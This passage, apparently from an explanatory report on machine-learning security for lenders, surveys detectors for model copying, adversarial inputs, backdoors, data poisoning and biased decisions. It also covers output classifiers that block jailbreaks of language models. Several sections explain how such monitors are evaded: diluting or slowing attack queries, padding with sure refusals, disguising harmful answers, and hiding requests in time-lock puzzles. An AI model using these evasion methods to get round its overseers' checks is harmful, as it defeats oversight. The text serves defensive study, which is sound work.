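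Hooda and colleagues checked the trade-off on two existing detectors for images, Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million pictures. At every setting they tried, a higher detection rate came with a higher false-positive rate. But they also found that spreading queries out gives the attacker a poorer estimate of which change will move the score most. For example, a loan applicant who varies income by $10,000 at a time will learn less about where the cut-off lies than one who varies it by $500.

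### The spacing of a copier's queries

Someone copying a model doesn't need to keep their queries near one input and may do better by spreading them widely. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, therefore look at how the distances between a client's queries are distributed. Distances between random points in a bounded space closely follow a bell curve, and they expected distances between honest queries to do much the same. Many copiers, however, make new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount, which produces many distances of the same size.

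For each query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class, leaving out earlier queries that nearly repeat others. After 100 such measurements it removes any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the rest:

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

The d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted by size, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and falls as they depart from that distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if W is below a threshold the owner chooses.

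PRADA worked very well on a model that reads handwritten digits. It produced no false positives and caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, shortly after the attacker had used up 100 natural images and switched to artificial ones. It took 5,560 queries to catch a third attack because the first 5,000 were random images. Random images have the spacing that the test treats as normal, and Juuti and colleagues used them to simulate an honest client. An owner who relied on PRADA would therefore do well to add Hall's check for random data.

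PRADA did less well on a model that recognises road signs. With the threshold at 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed one of the four attacks. At 0.94 it caught that attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms for one honest client, a simulated car that photographed each sign 30 times as it approached. The published false-positive rate at this setting (the share of 50-query stretches that contained an alarm) is 0.1 per cent, but it excludes the car. A broker whose clients come in groups, such as the staff of one factory and then the staff of one hospital, would produce the same mixture of short and long distances as the car.

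PRADA's test fails on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied it to queries sent to language models. It flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users' query streams and 49.0 per cent of attackers'. SEAT, another detector designed for images, looks for accounts with many similar pairs of queries. On text, it flagged 14.3 per cent of honest users and 15.0 per cent of attackers. Its designers had reported a false-positive rate below 0.05 per cent on images.

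### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that honest queries have a particular shape. Their detector compares a traffic window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, with past queries that the owner believes to be honest, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

A language model first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector then measures how alike two embeddings x and y are with a function k(x, y), which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a batch X of m honest queries and a window Y of n new ones, it calculates the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

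MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

The detector adds the average similarity within the honest batch to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The first two averages leave out the comparison of a query with itself. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.62, the result is 0.06. If the batch and the window come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is near zero.

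The owner can decide how far from zero is too far without examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared honest batches with each other in 1,000 random pairs and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The measured false-positive rate was 0.3 per cent of honest windows, below the expected 5 per cent. This is probably because the detector compares each new window with 20 honest batches and averages the results, which removes much of the chance variation that the threshold allows for. With a single comparison, the rate was 5.3 per cent.

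The detector was tested on 14 combinations of honest and attacking queries, drawn from four published ways of copying language models. The table gives its detection rate for windows with different shares of attack queries. The last column is calculated from the formula. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window containing only attack queries.

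| Attack queries in the window | Number out of 1,500 | Detection rate | Expected MMD² compared with a pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% | 1/400 |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% | 1/100 |
| 25% | 375 | 100% | 1/16 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 100% | 1 |

Diluting attack queries with honest ones makes them much harder to detect because the signal scales with the square of the attacker's share of the traffic. Halving that share cuts the signal to a quarter. Liu and colleagues tried six other methods, and only one was more sensitive than the MMD detector to the most diluted attacks. It uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of honest traffic, and it caught 70.5 per cent of the windows in which 5 per cent of queries were attacks. But it also flagged 14.2 per cent of honest windows, nearly 50 times as many as the MMD detector.

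Window size matters as much as the attacker's share of queries. In tests on five of the 14 combinations, the detector caught 74.4 per cent of windows with 5 per cent attack queries when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2 per cent when each held 100. With 10 per cent attack queries, the rates were 93.6 and 4.8 per cent. A small window contains few attack queries, and two small batches of honest queries differ a lot by chance, so the owner has to set a high threshold. For the 1,500-query windows with 5 per cent attack queries, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection from 74.4 to 83.6 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 1.6 per cent.

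A window of 1,500 queries is long for a lender. The decision tree for German credit data mentioned earlier took only 1,150 queries to copy, so a broker could copy such a model before the queries from their account filled one window. The method suits language models better, because people who copy those send millions of queries.

The low false-positive rate also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the honest windows, which they drew at random from the same collection of texts as the reference batches. In several tests the honest queries were film reviews or news reports while the attackers' queries came from Wikipedia, so the detector may have been recognising a change of subject. An honest new customer who sent encyclopaedia articles to a film-review service would probably set off the same alarm, and so might a broker who began to serve farmers after years of serving nurses. The experiment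 doesn't show how often this would happen, because it included no honest customers whose queries differed from the rest.

### Attack queries among the honest ones

A detector that learns from past traffic is vulnerable to data poisoning. If someone was already copying the model when the owner collected the reference queries, the detector will treat some of the attack queries as normal. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to the reference pool and setting the threshold again.

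| Attack queries in the reference pool | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

(The figures for a clean pool differ slightly from those above because they come from one random run instead of three.)

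With 5 per cent contamination, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of honest windows but only 0.3 per cent of those in which 5 per cent of the queries came from an attacker. This again follows from the formula, because a window with 5 per cent attack queries has the same composition as the contaminated pool, so its MMD² is near zero, while a clean window now differs from the pool. The owner would at least notice a problem, since most of the traffic would raise alarms. Contamination of 1 per cent is harder to notice because it left the false-positive rate unchanged, but it still cut detection of the most diluted attacks by about half.

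Liu and colleagues recommend starting with queries the owner has reason to trust and controlling later additions. A lender, for example, could start with applications from people whose loans it has since audited. But those applications are several years old, so the detector might flag this month's honest applicants because of drift. Fresh applications avoid that problem but are more likely to be contaminated.

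### Copiers who know about the detector

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a copier who knows about the detector can avoid it. For one attack on a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, they tried two methods of choosing queries that looked more like honest traffic. When attack queries made up 5 per cent of the window, the detection rate fell from 84 per cent to 70 per cent with one method and 78 per cent with the other. When attack queries made up 10 per cent or more, the detector still caught every window.

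Adapting the attack also made the copy worse. The original attack's surrogate judged 76.4 per cent of reviews correctly, while the surrogates from both adapted versions judged about 67 per cent correctly. Since guessing would be right about half the time, the attacker lost roughly a third of the accuracy gained by copying. PRADA seems to hinder attackers in a different way, since Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knew its rule exactly would need at least four to eleven times as many queries to avoid an alarm.

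These results cover particular attackers, and Liu and colleagues expect that stronger ones could preserve more of the copy's accuracy. If its cryptographic assumption holds, Karchmer's theorem implies that for decision trees some copier could evade any efficient detector of this kind and still succeed. The experiment suggests that the copiers of 2026 could not yet do this, at least on film reviews.

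A copier who sends queries slowly may not need to disguise them. If a service receives 100,000 queries a day and the copier sends 1,000 of them, the attack makes up 1 per cent of the combined traffic, and the expected MMD² is a ten-thousandth of its value for attack traffic alone. The copier would still collect 365,000 answers in a year. The attack would be much easier to see if the owner examined each account separately and the copier used only one.

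## Do a model's outputs show that it is being manipulated?

Copying a model does not change its answers, so an owner who cannot identify a copier's queries will not find them by studying the outputs either. Manipulating a model, however, benefits the attacker only if it changes an answer. A lender can look for changed answers individually or in its monthly totals, and can also examine the calculations that produced them.

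### Comparing the model with a simpler one

The 2019 O'Reilly essay proposes scoring every new case with both the deployed model and a benchmark model, and treating a large gap between the scores as a possible sign of manipulation. The 2020 O'Reilly report recommends "some reasonable threshold" for the gap but does not explain how to choose one. The lender could run both models on past applications it has audited, and set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of them exceed it.

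Suppose that this gap is 25 percentage points, and that the benchmark is a logistic regression that estimates the chance of repayment, p, by the rule

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.2 + 0.02 × income − 4 × debt ratio

with income in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $30,000 has a debt ratio of 0.6. The right-hand side comes to 1.2 + 1.0 − 2.4 = −0.2, so p is 45 per cent. But an insider has planted a rule in the deployed model's code that recognises the exact loan amount on this form and returns 95 per cent. The gap is 50 points, and the lender flags the application.

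Now suppose there is no hidden rule and the applicant falsely claims to earn $75,000. The debt ratio falls to 0.4, and the benchmark's estimate rises to 75 per cent. If the deployed model gives 80 per cent, the gap is only 5 points and the lender notices nothing, because both models received the same false income. The comparison works best when the attacker has changed only one of the models, for example with a backdoor or poisoned data that the benchmark was not trained on.

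Hall, Gill and Cox expect a transparent benchmark to be harder to hack than a complex model. But the obvious benchmark for credit scoring is logistic regression, one of the models that Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked with some success. A lender could train its benchmark on manipulated applications. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' tests, such training greatly improved resistance to the attack used in training and to similar ones, but helped much less against random corruption of the data.

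Theory also gives a reason to doubt that a second model will always help. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that when attackers have roughly the square of the defender's computing resources, every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all sufficiently small attackers or an attack that fools all sufficiently small defenders. Those defenders cannot tell the attack's inputs from ordinary ones. A deployed model, its benchmark and the comparison between them count together as one defender, so if credit scoring had such an attack, adding a small benchmark would not stop it. Nobody has shown that credit scoring has one, and the paper's explicit example is an artificial task built from public-key encryption.

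### Honest disagreements between the models

A lender pays for a complex model because it decides some cases better than a simple one, and the two models must disagree on those cases. If the simple benchmark model makes the right decision for 83 per cent of applicants and the deployed model for 88 per cent, they disagree about at least 5 per cent, or 500 of 10,000 applicants a month. The figure rises to 29 per cent if the two models never get the same applicant wrong.

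Two equally accurate models can give different outputs for the same applicant. If each is right 88 per cent of the time, they could disagree about up to 24 per cent of applicants. Hall, Gill and Cox mention the "multiplicity of good models", meaning that a dataset may have a huge number of acceptable models.

The lender can keep its false-positive rate at 1 per cent whichever models it uses, because it sets the threshold using honest cases. But the more the complex model adds to the benchmark, the higher that threshold has to be. If it rose from 25 to 40 points, a hidden rule that raised the applicant's score by 35 points, from 45 to 80 per cent, would go undetected. The honest applicants the lender still flagged would often be those the complex model was meant to help. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that machine-learning models can use utility payments and mobile-phone data to assess people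 without a credit history. A benchmark that lacks those fields will tend to disagree with the complex model about these people.

The 2020 report also warns that scoring a case twice takes longer. A logistic regression benchmark only adds up a few numbers, so it should add little delay, but an older system that has to look up its own data could add more.

Protecting the benchmark is harder. The 2019 essay calls for "serious precautions" to keep it secure and unaltered, since an insider who can edit the scoring code may be able to edit the benchmark too. Putting separate staff in charge of the benchmark would help. Retraining it on audited loans is safer, but those loans are out of date, and recent applications may be poisoned. Choosing reference queries for an input detector involves the same tradeoff.

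### Control limits on the approval rate

A cheaper check needs no second model. The lender counts how many applications its model approves and investigates if the rate leaves a normal range. Factories have long used such ranges, called control limits, to notice when a machine has gone wrong. The usual limits are three standard errors on either side of the normal rate p, for batches of n decisions:

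p ± 3 √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the lender normally approves 30 per cent of applications and checks them in batches of 1,000, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points and the limits are about 25.7 and 34.3 per cent. An unmanipulated batch falls outside these limits by chance about once in 370 batches. At ten batches a month, that is about one false alarm every three years, as long as the approval rate for unmanipulated batches stays the same.

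Suppose that a share m of the applications are manipulated and the model approves all of them. The expected approval rate is then 0.3 + 0.7m, which reaches the upper limit when m is about 6.2 per cent. An attacker, or a group using the same trick, could therefore send about 60 of every 1,000 applications before the expected rate reached the limit. Even at that point, about half of the batches would still fall within the limit by chance.

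| Decisions in a batch | Upper limit | Manipulated share that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.3% | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 31.4% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 30.4% | 0.6% |

Larger batches tighten the limits, but only in proportion to the square root of their size. The 20 dishonest applicants among 10,000 in the earlier example would raise the approval rate by 0.14 percentage points. To detect a steady shift of that size, the lender would need a batch of about 960,000 decisions, or eight years of applications. In that time, a recession or a new advertising campaign would change the approval rate among honest applicants by much more.

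Control limits can therefore catch a widely used trick, a poisoned model that approves or refuses far too many people, or a faulty update. They will miss an insider who manipulates the model to get one loan. An attacker who knows about the limits can also hide a larger campaign by sending seven applications that are sure to be refused for every three manipulated ones, which keeps the approval rate at 30 per cent.

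### Activity inside the model

Attackers who use the same trick may barely change the approval rate but still produce an unusual pattern inside the model. The activation analysis described in the 2019 essay compares how many applications reach each leaf, or final category, of a decision tree in training and in live traffic. In the case mentioned earlier, one leaf's share of applications jumped from 0.1 per cent to 75 per cent within an hour. For a neural network, the owner would compare the average activity of its units instead.

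The lender could raise an alarm long before that. If 60 applications arrive in an hour, it should expect 0.06 of them to fall in such a leaf, whereas 75 per cent would be 45 applications. In a tree with 1,000 leaves of this size, an alarm triggered by three applications in any one leaf within an hour would go off by chance about every 29 hours. With a threshold of four, it would go off by chance about once in 1,900 hours, or roughly once in a working year. These figures assume that honest applicants arrive independently, which they may not do if a broker submits applications for the staff of one factory on the same morning.

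Spreading applications over time helps attackers less against leaf counts than against control limits. The leaf should receive about 10 of a month's 10,000 applications, with a standard deviation of about 3. If all 20 manipulated applications land there, the count rises to about 30, more than six standard deviations above normal. The same 20 applications were undetectable in the approval rate, and they would also be undetectable in the leaf counts if each used a different profile and reached a different leaf.

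Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, adapted this idea to single applications. Many credit models add up the results of dozens of trees, so each application reaches a combination of leaves, one per tree. Most possible combinations never occur in training. For a housing dataset of 20,600 records, a model of eight small trees had 385,214 possible combinations. Devos and colleagues expected adversarial examples to reach combinations not seen in training, because a small change to an input can move it to different leaves in many trees at once.

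The detector finds a new case's closest match among past cases that received the same answer, then counts the trees in which the two cases reach different leaves. For example, if a newly approved application differs from its closest match in 4 of 50 trees, it is probably ordinary, but if it differs in 19, the model has reached its answer in an unusual way.

In tests on eight datasets, this count was the best detector overall. Isolation forests, which check only whether the input is unusual, mostly did poorly. A method that flagged cases where the model was uncertain caught attacks that pushed an input just past the model's decision boundary, but it often missed larger changes because the model could then be very confident in its wrong answer. The new detector took less than a millisecond per case on average, which is fast enough for a lender.

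Devos and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be hard to set in practice. Their attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for a false application that reaches the same leaves as an honest one.

### Recognising adversarial examples

Research on images shows how much this kind of knowledge can help an attacker. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them. One was a second neural network trained to tell natural images from altered ones. It caught 98 per cent of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function and searched for images that fooled both. They succeeded every time, and their changes to the images were on average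 only about 13 per cent larger than when they attacked the classifier alone.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with parts of it randomly switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied. On small colour photographs, attackers had to make changes five times as large to evade it, but the changes were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner recommended that researchers test detectors against attackers who know about them, and report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

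Many researchers had turned to detection because they thought it easier than building a classifier that gives the right answer for altered inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small. Suppose that a detector is reliable for changes up to a distance ε. It accepts honest inputs and labels them correctly, and it never accepts a wrong label for an input altered by up to ε. Anyone who has it can build a classifier that gives the right label for changes up to ε/2:

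1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something that the detector accepts, and use the label of that.

The search always succeeds because the honest input lies within the search area, since the attacker moved it by at most ε/2. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the honest input, and within that distance the detector accepts only the right label. For example, if a lender's detector worked for incomes misstated by up to $10,000, the lender could decide correctly despite misstatements of up to $5,000. Searching one field is easy, but searching all possible changes to an image would take far too long, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier.

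Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether published claims are plausible. One detector for small photographs reportedly kept 75 per cent accuracy for changes up to size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy for changes up to 1.45. The best classifier known at the time managed 30 per cent. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers much better than any that existed. Their designers had probably tested them against weak attacks, and other researchers later broke many of them. The theorem does not show that detection is impossible, and it applies only to attacks that make limited changes to an honest input. It may not cover a backdoor's trigger or an impersonator's form, which need not be close to anything the attacker could honestly have sent.

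Later research has produced detectors that are proven to catch every manipulation up to a given size, but they also flag many honest inputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the fact that a small change cannot take an input far past the line between two answers. Suppose the lender approves scores above 50, and $1,000 of extra income never adds more than half a point. An applicant who should be refused but overstates their income by up to $10,000 can then score at most 55. The lender would catch every such applicant by checking everyone between 50 and 55, but it would also check all the honest applicants in that range. To catch overstatements of up to $40,000, it would have to check everyone between 50 and 70.

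The same thing happened with photographs. On a standard classifier for small colour images, both versions of the detector caught every successful attack tested, but the false-positive rate rose from about 15 per cent for the smallest changes to about 93 per cent for changes ten times as large. Even these larger changes altered each colour value by an average of only about 1 per cent of its range. After Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier to resist attacks, the rate for the larger changes fell to 32 per cent. The lowest false-positive rate was 3.6 per cent, on a more modern classifier and for very small changes.

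The proof requires a firm limit on how fast the scores can change, which nobody can usefully calculate for ordinary networks. The detector estimates the limit instead, so only 62 to 82 per cent of the attacks on the standard classifier were both caught and covered by the proof. Even among attackers who knew about the detector, none got past it on the small photographs, and at most 2.8 per cent did on larger ones.

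Detectors without such a basis remain easy to evade. *TriScore* (2026) tested a detector that looks for inputs unlike the training data, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. An attacker who ignored the detector fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 16 to 77 per cent of images, depending on the classifier, while one who took the detector into account succeeded on 86 to 99 per cent.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, adding it to a classifier that already classified 56 per cent of attacked images correctly raised the share either classified correctly or caught to 83 per cent. With a classifier that had classified only 7 per cent correctly, the share rose to 77 per cent. Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to test such large improvements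 with stronger attacks before relying on them.

### Output classifiers for language models

The owner of a large language model cannot compare its answers with a benchmark's by subtraction, but can use a second model, called an output classifier, to check them for anything the owner has forbidden. Developers use these classifiers mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

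*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system reads each answer together with the question, because testers had beaten an earlier version by having Claude disguise its answers so that they looked harmless on their own. The first stage, a linear probe, uses very little computation. It calculates a weighted sum of the activity inside Claude as it writes. When the sum is high, a small language model also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the first stage sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent.

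Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attacks, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05 per cent of all traffic. A service with 10 million queries a day would still get 5,000 flags. The predecessor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. But Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt a version of the old system for comparison, and it flagged 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

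The saving in computing is clearer. The new system needs 3.5 per cent as much computing as the rebuilt one. The original added 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, so if the rebuilt version adds about as much, the new one adds less than 1 per cent.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to beat the new system. They found one serious weakness, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. At the rate testers had found weaknesses in the rebuilt system, they would have found about four. If the new system were no safer than the rebuilt one, testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so this test alone is only moderate evidence that it is safer. The test does show that a classifier that needs little compute can make attacks slow and difficult while bothering few honest users. But the classifier looks for only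 one kind of content, so it isn't designed to flag a case where somebody manipulates Claude into recommending a bad investment.

Some harmful answers may be impossible to recognise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed, long calculation to solve. An attacker could hide a forbidden request in such a puzzle. A model with enough computing time could solve the puzzle and answer the request, but a prompt filter with much less computing time could not detect the request.

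Ball and colleagues prove that every language model has a counterpart that runs about as fast and gives answers that are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the original model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They constructed both the counterpart and the standard of harm for the proof, so the result does not mean that Claude's dangerous answers are hidden in this way. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee its safety. The proof does not directly apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activity, but it also does not imply that such a probe will succeed.

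## Is a shift in discrimination a sign of attack?

A model can begin to treat one group of people worse without changing its overall approval rate. If a lender's model wrongly refuses 20 women and wrongly approves 20 men, the total number of approvals stays the same and within its control limits. The 2020 O'Reilly report recommends testing for discrimination while a model is in use, in real time if possible, because somebody could attack the model to make it discriminatory.

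The attacker could poison the training data or plant a rule in the scoring code that never approves a particular group. In the 2019 O'Reilly essay, Hall likens such poisoning to a denial-of-service attack because it deprives people of loans they deserve. The attacker may want to hurt the group. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that somebody might instead make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it, or bias credit decisions for profit.

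A model that was fair in testing can also become unfair without an attacker. The people who apply next year will differ from those in the test data, and according to the 2020 report, even measures meant to reduce discrimination can do harm in the long run. About 95 per cent of the publicly reported AI incidents described earlier involved no attacker, so a lender that finds a shift should first suspect an ordinary cause.

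### Attacks that made models less fair

The best-known real case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. In March 2016, some users sent it racist and abusive messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. The "one famous example" in the 2020 O'Reilly report of a system hacked to be discriminatory is probably Tay. But Tay did not approve or refuse anybody, so there were no rates to compare between groups, and anyone could see the problem by reading its posts.

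The evidence about models that make decisions comes from experiments. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) used data on 6,167 offenders from Broward County, Florida, and a model that predicted which of them would be arrested again. In the experiment, the attacker takes a real record, reverses its recorded outcome and adds it to the training data. The attacker then calculates which changes to the record's other fields would most increase the retrained model's bias against one group and in favour of the other, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats this until the bias stops increasing.

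The attack widened the gap between the groups but had a smaller effect on accuracy. A conventional poisoning attack, aimed only at accuracy, affected fairness much less. Attackers who could not see the real model had to prepare their records on a substitute. When those records made up more than about 20 per cent of the data, the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell far enough for an owner to notice. The attack had less effect on decision trees and random forests, which many lenders use, than on logistic regression.

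Mehrabi and colleagues tried a simpler method, the anchoring attack. The attacker picks a real person from the favoured group who had a bad outcome and adds near-copies of that record with good outcomes. The attacker then picks someone from the other group who had a good outcome and adds near-copies with bad outcomes. After retraining, the model gives better results to people like the first person and worse results to people like the second. Mehrabi and colleagues restricted the attacker to records that an anomaly detector would accept, so a lender's input checks may miss them.

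In a newer comparison, Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, ran the anchoring attack beside one of their own on a German credit dataset with 800 training records. Their attack looks for people whose prediction does not match their gender in the desired way, and adds copies of their records with the outcome changed to match. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between the two genders' rates of positive predictions. All figures are changes in percentage points after the attacker had added as many false records as there were real ones. (A nearest-neighbour model classifies a record by looking at the most similar past records.)

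| Model | Anchoring attack: parity gap | Anchoring attack: accuracy | Chan and Tong's attack: parity gap | Chan and Tong's attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +37.2 | −6.5 | +78.2 | −23.5 |
| Decision tree | −4.1 | −10.0 | +63.7 | −21.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | −8.3 | −1.5 | +15.2 | −18.5 |

Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by 23.5 points, which means 47 more mistakes on a test set of 200 people, though they describe the effect as minimal. A lender would see that fall in any ordinary test if the test records were clean. The anchoring attack on logistic regression gives a better reason to test for discrimination. It caused only 13 more mistakes, which a lender might blame on a bad year, but widened the parity gap by 37 points.

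These figures almost certainly exaggerate the danger to a lender. A lender that retrains on a year's 120,000 applications would have to overlook another 120,000 false ones. Chan and Tong also gave their models each person's gender as an input. They prove that enough false records of the right kind will make naive Bayes, a simple type of model, predict from gender alone, because the attack makes every other field uninformative. US lenders normally leave gender and race out of their models, so an attacker would have to use fields that are only correlated with gender or race.

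None of these works reports a deliberate attack of this kind on a lending or hiring model in use, though they treat lenders as possible targets. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. An owner who finds a biased model will usually blame biased historical data, and Chan and Tong point out that an attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the affected group.

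### The adverse impact ratio

The usual measure of discrimination in lending is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discrimination. The rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for testing job applicants, and lenders later began using it.

Suppose that a large lender decides 1,000 applications in a day. It approves 300 of 500 applicants in the reference group and 255 of 500 in the other group. The rates are 60 and 51 per cent, and the ratio is 0.85, which passes. But another day's applicants would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

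√(1/255 − 1/500 + 1/300 − 1/500) ≈ 0.057

and this gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.76 to 0.95. One day's data therefore cannot distinguish a ratio of 0.85 from one of 0.77, which would fail. To rule out 0.8, the lender would need about 3,400 applications with the same approval rates.

Small groups are harder to test. If the 1,000 applicants included only 100 from the second group, and the lender approved 51 of them, the interval would run from 0.70 to 1.04. So an attacker who targets a small minority is less likely to be caught quickly than one who targets women.

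The four-fifths rule is also the wrong threshold for detecting an attack. It would flag a model whose ratio has been 0.78 for years, which may be unlawful or unfair but hasn't changed, and it would miss a clear change such as a drop from 0.98 to 0.85. For security, the lender should compare the ratio with the model's own past. If somebody planted a rule that refused 20 more people a day in the second group, the ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.78. A drop of that size is well within one day's chance variation, but after five days the pooled ratio would be about three standard errors below normal.

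### Testing every day

A lender that tests daily with the ordinary 95 per cent interval will get many false alarms. Even if nothing changes, the test raises an alarm on about one day in 20. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 working days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, and testing three separate groups each day raises it to about 95 per cent. Pooling all the data since the start and testing again each morning does not solve the problem, because every new test can still raise a false alarm.

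*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that watches a stream of decisions and updates its estimate of their fairness after each one, without needing to see inside the model. The paper distinguishes pointwise sound monitors, which give an interval with, say, a 95 per cent chance of being right at any one moment, from uniformly sound monitors, which have a 95 per cent chance of being right at every moment, including all future ones. Users can therefore check a uniformly sound monitor as often as they like.

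A simple way to get the second guarantee is to divide the permitted 5 per cent of error among the days. The first day gets half, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and day t gets 1 / (t(t + 1)). These shares never add up to more than one, however long the monitoring lasts. If the lender's approval rates stay at 60 and 51 per cent and it pools all its decisions, the intervals are roughly as follows.

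| Days pooled | Interval with a 95% guarantee for that day | Interval with a 95% guarantee for all days together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

The drawback is a wider interval. Henzinger and colleagues use more refined statistical tools to keep it narrow. Their monitors took less than a millisecond per decision in tests that included simulated bank loans.

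Pooling data from all days is a slow way to detect an attack, though. If the rule that refuses 20 people a day appeared on day 101, the 100 earlier days would dilute its effect, and the all-days interval would take about 40 more working days to exclude 0.85. A monitor started on the day of the attack would typically take six. Since the lender doesn't know that day in advance, it could start a new monitor every week and run several at once, dividing the permitted error among them.

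The guarantees also depend on how the decisions arise. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023), which the 2025 paper extends, covers cases in which the monitor sees an applicant's group and the decision but not the credit score. To do so, it assumes that the system has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, which an attack or a recession would disturb. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) allows the population to change in response to the decisions, but provides only the pointwise guarantee.

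### Unknown groups and late outcomes

Henzinger and colleagues assume in their lending example that the monitor has data on each applicant's group, which lenders often lack. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about race or sex unless the loan is for a home. Even when they may ask, some applicants leave the question blank. The lender can at least track the approval rate of those applicants as if they were another group.

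Many lenders instead estimate race from an applicant's surname and address. Suppose this estimate is right for 80 per cent of people in each of two equal groups, whose true approval rates are 60 and 51 per cent, and that its errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The people it places in the reference group then come from both groups, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 51 = 58.2 per cent. The rate for the other group is 52.8 per cent. The true ratio of 0.85 therefore appears as 0.91, and a drop to 0.78 appears as a drop to 0.86.

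The proxy shrinks every gap to 60 per cent of its real size, so the lender needs about 2.8 times as many applications to detect it as reliably. The lender can correct the estimate if it knows the proxy's error rate, but this doesn't recover the lost precision. The proxy's errors may also be related to the lender's decisions. If a planted rule refuses people from certain streets, and the proxy uses those streets to guess race, the gap between races could look larger than it is.

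The lender can calculate the adverse impact ratio as soon as it has made its decisions, but the ratio does not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Another measure, equal opportunity, accounts for repayment by comparing approval rates only among people who would repay on time. However, it needs repayment records, which arrive slowly and never cover refused applicants. Early missed payments can serve as a provisional outcome.

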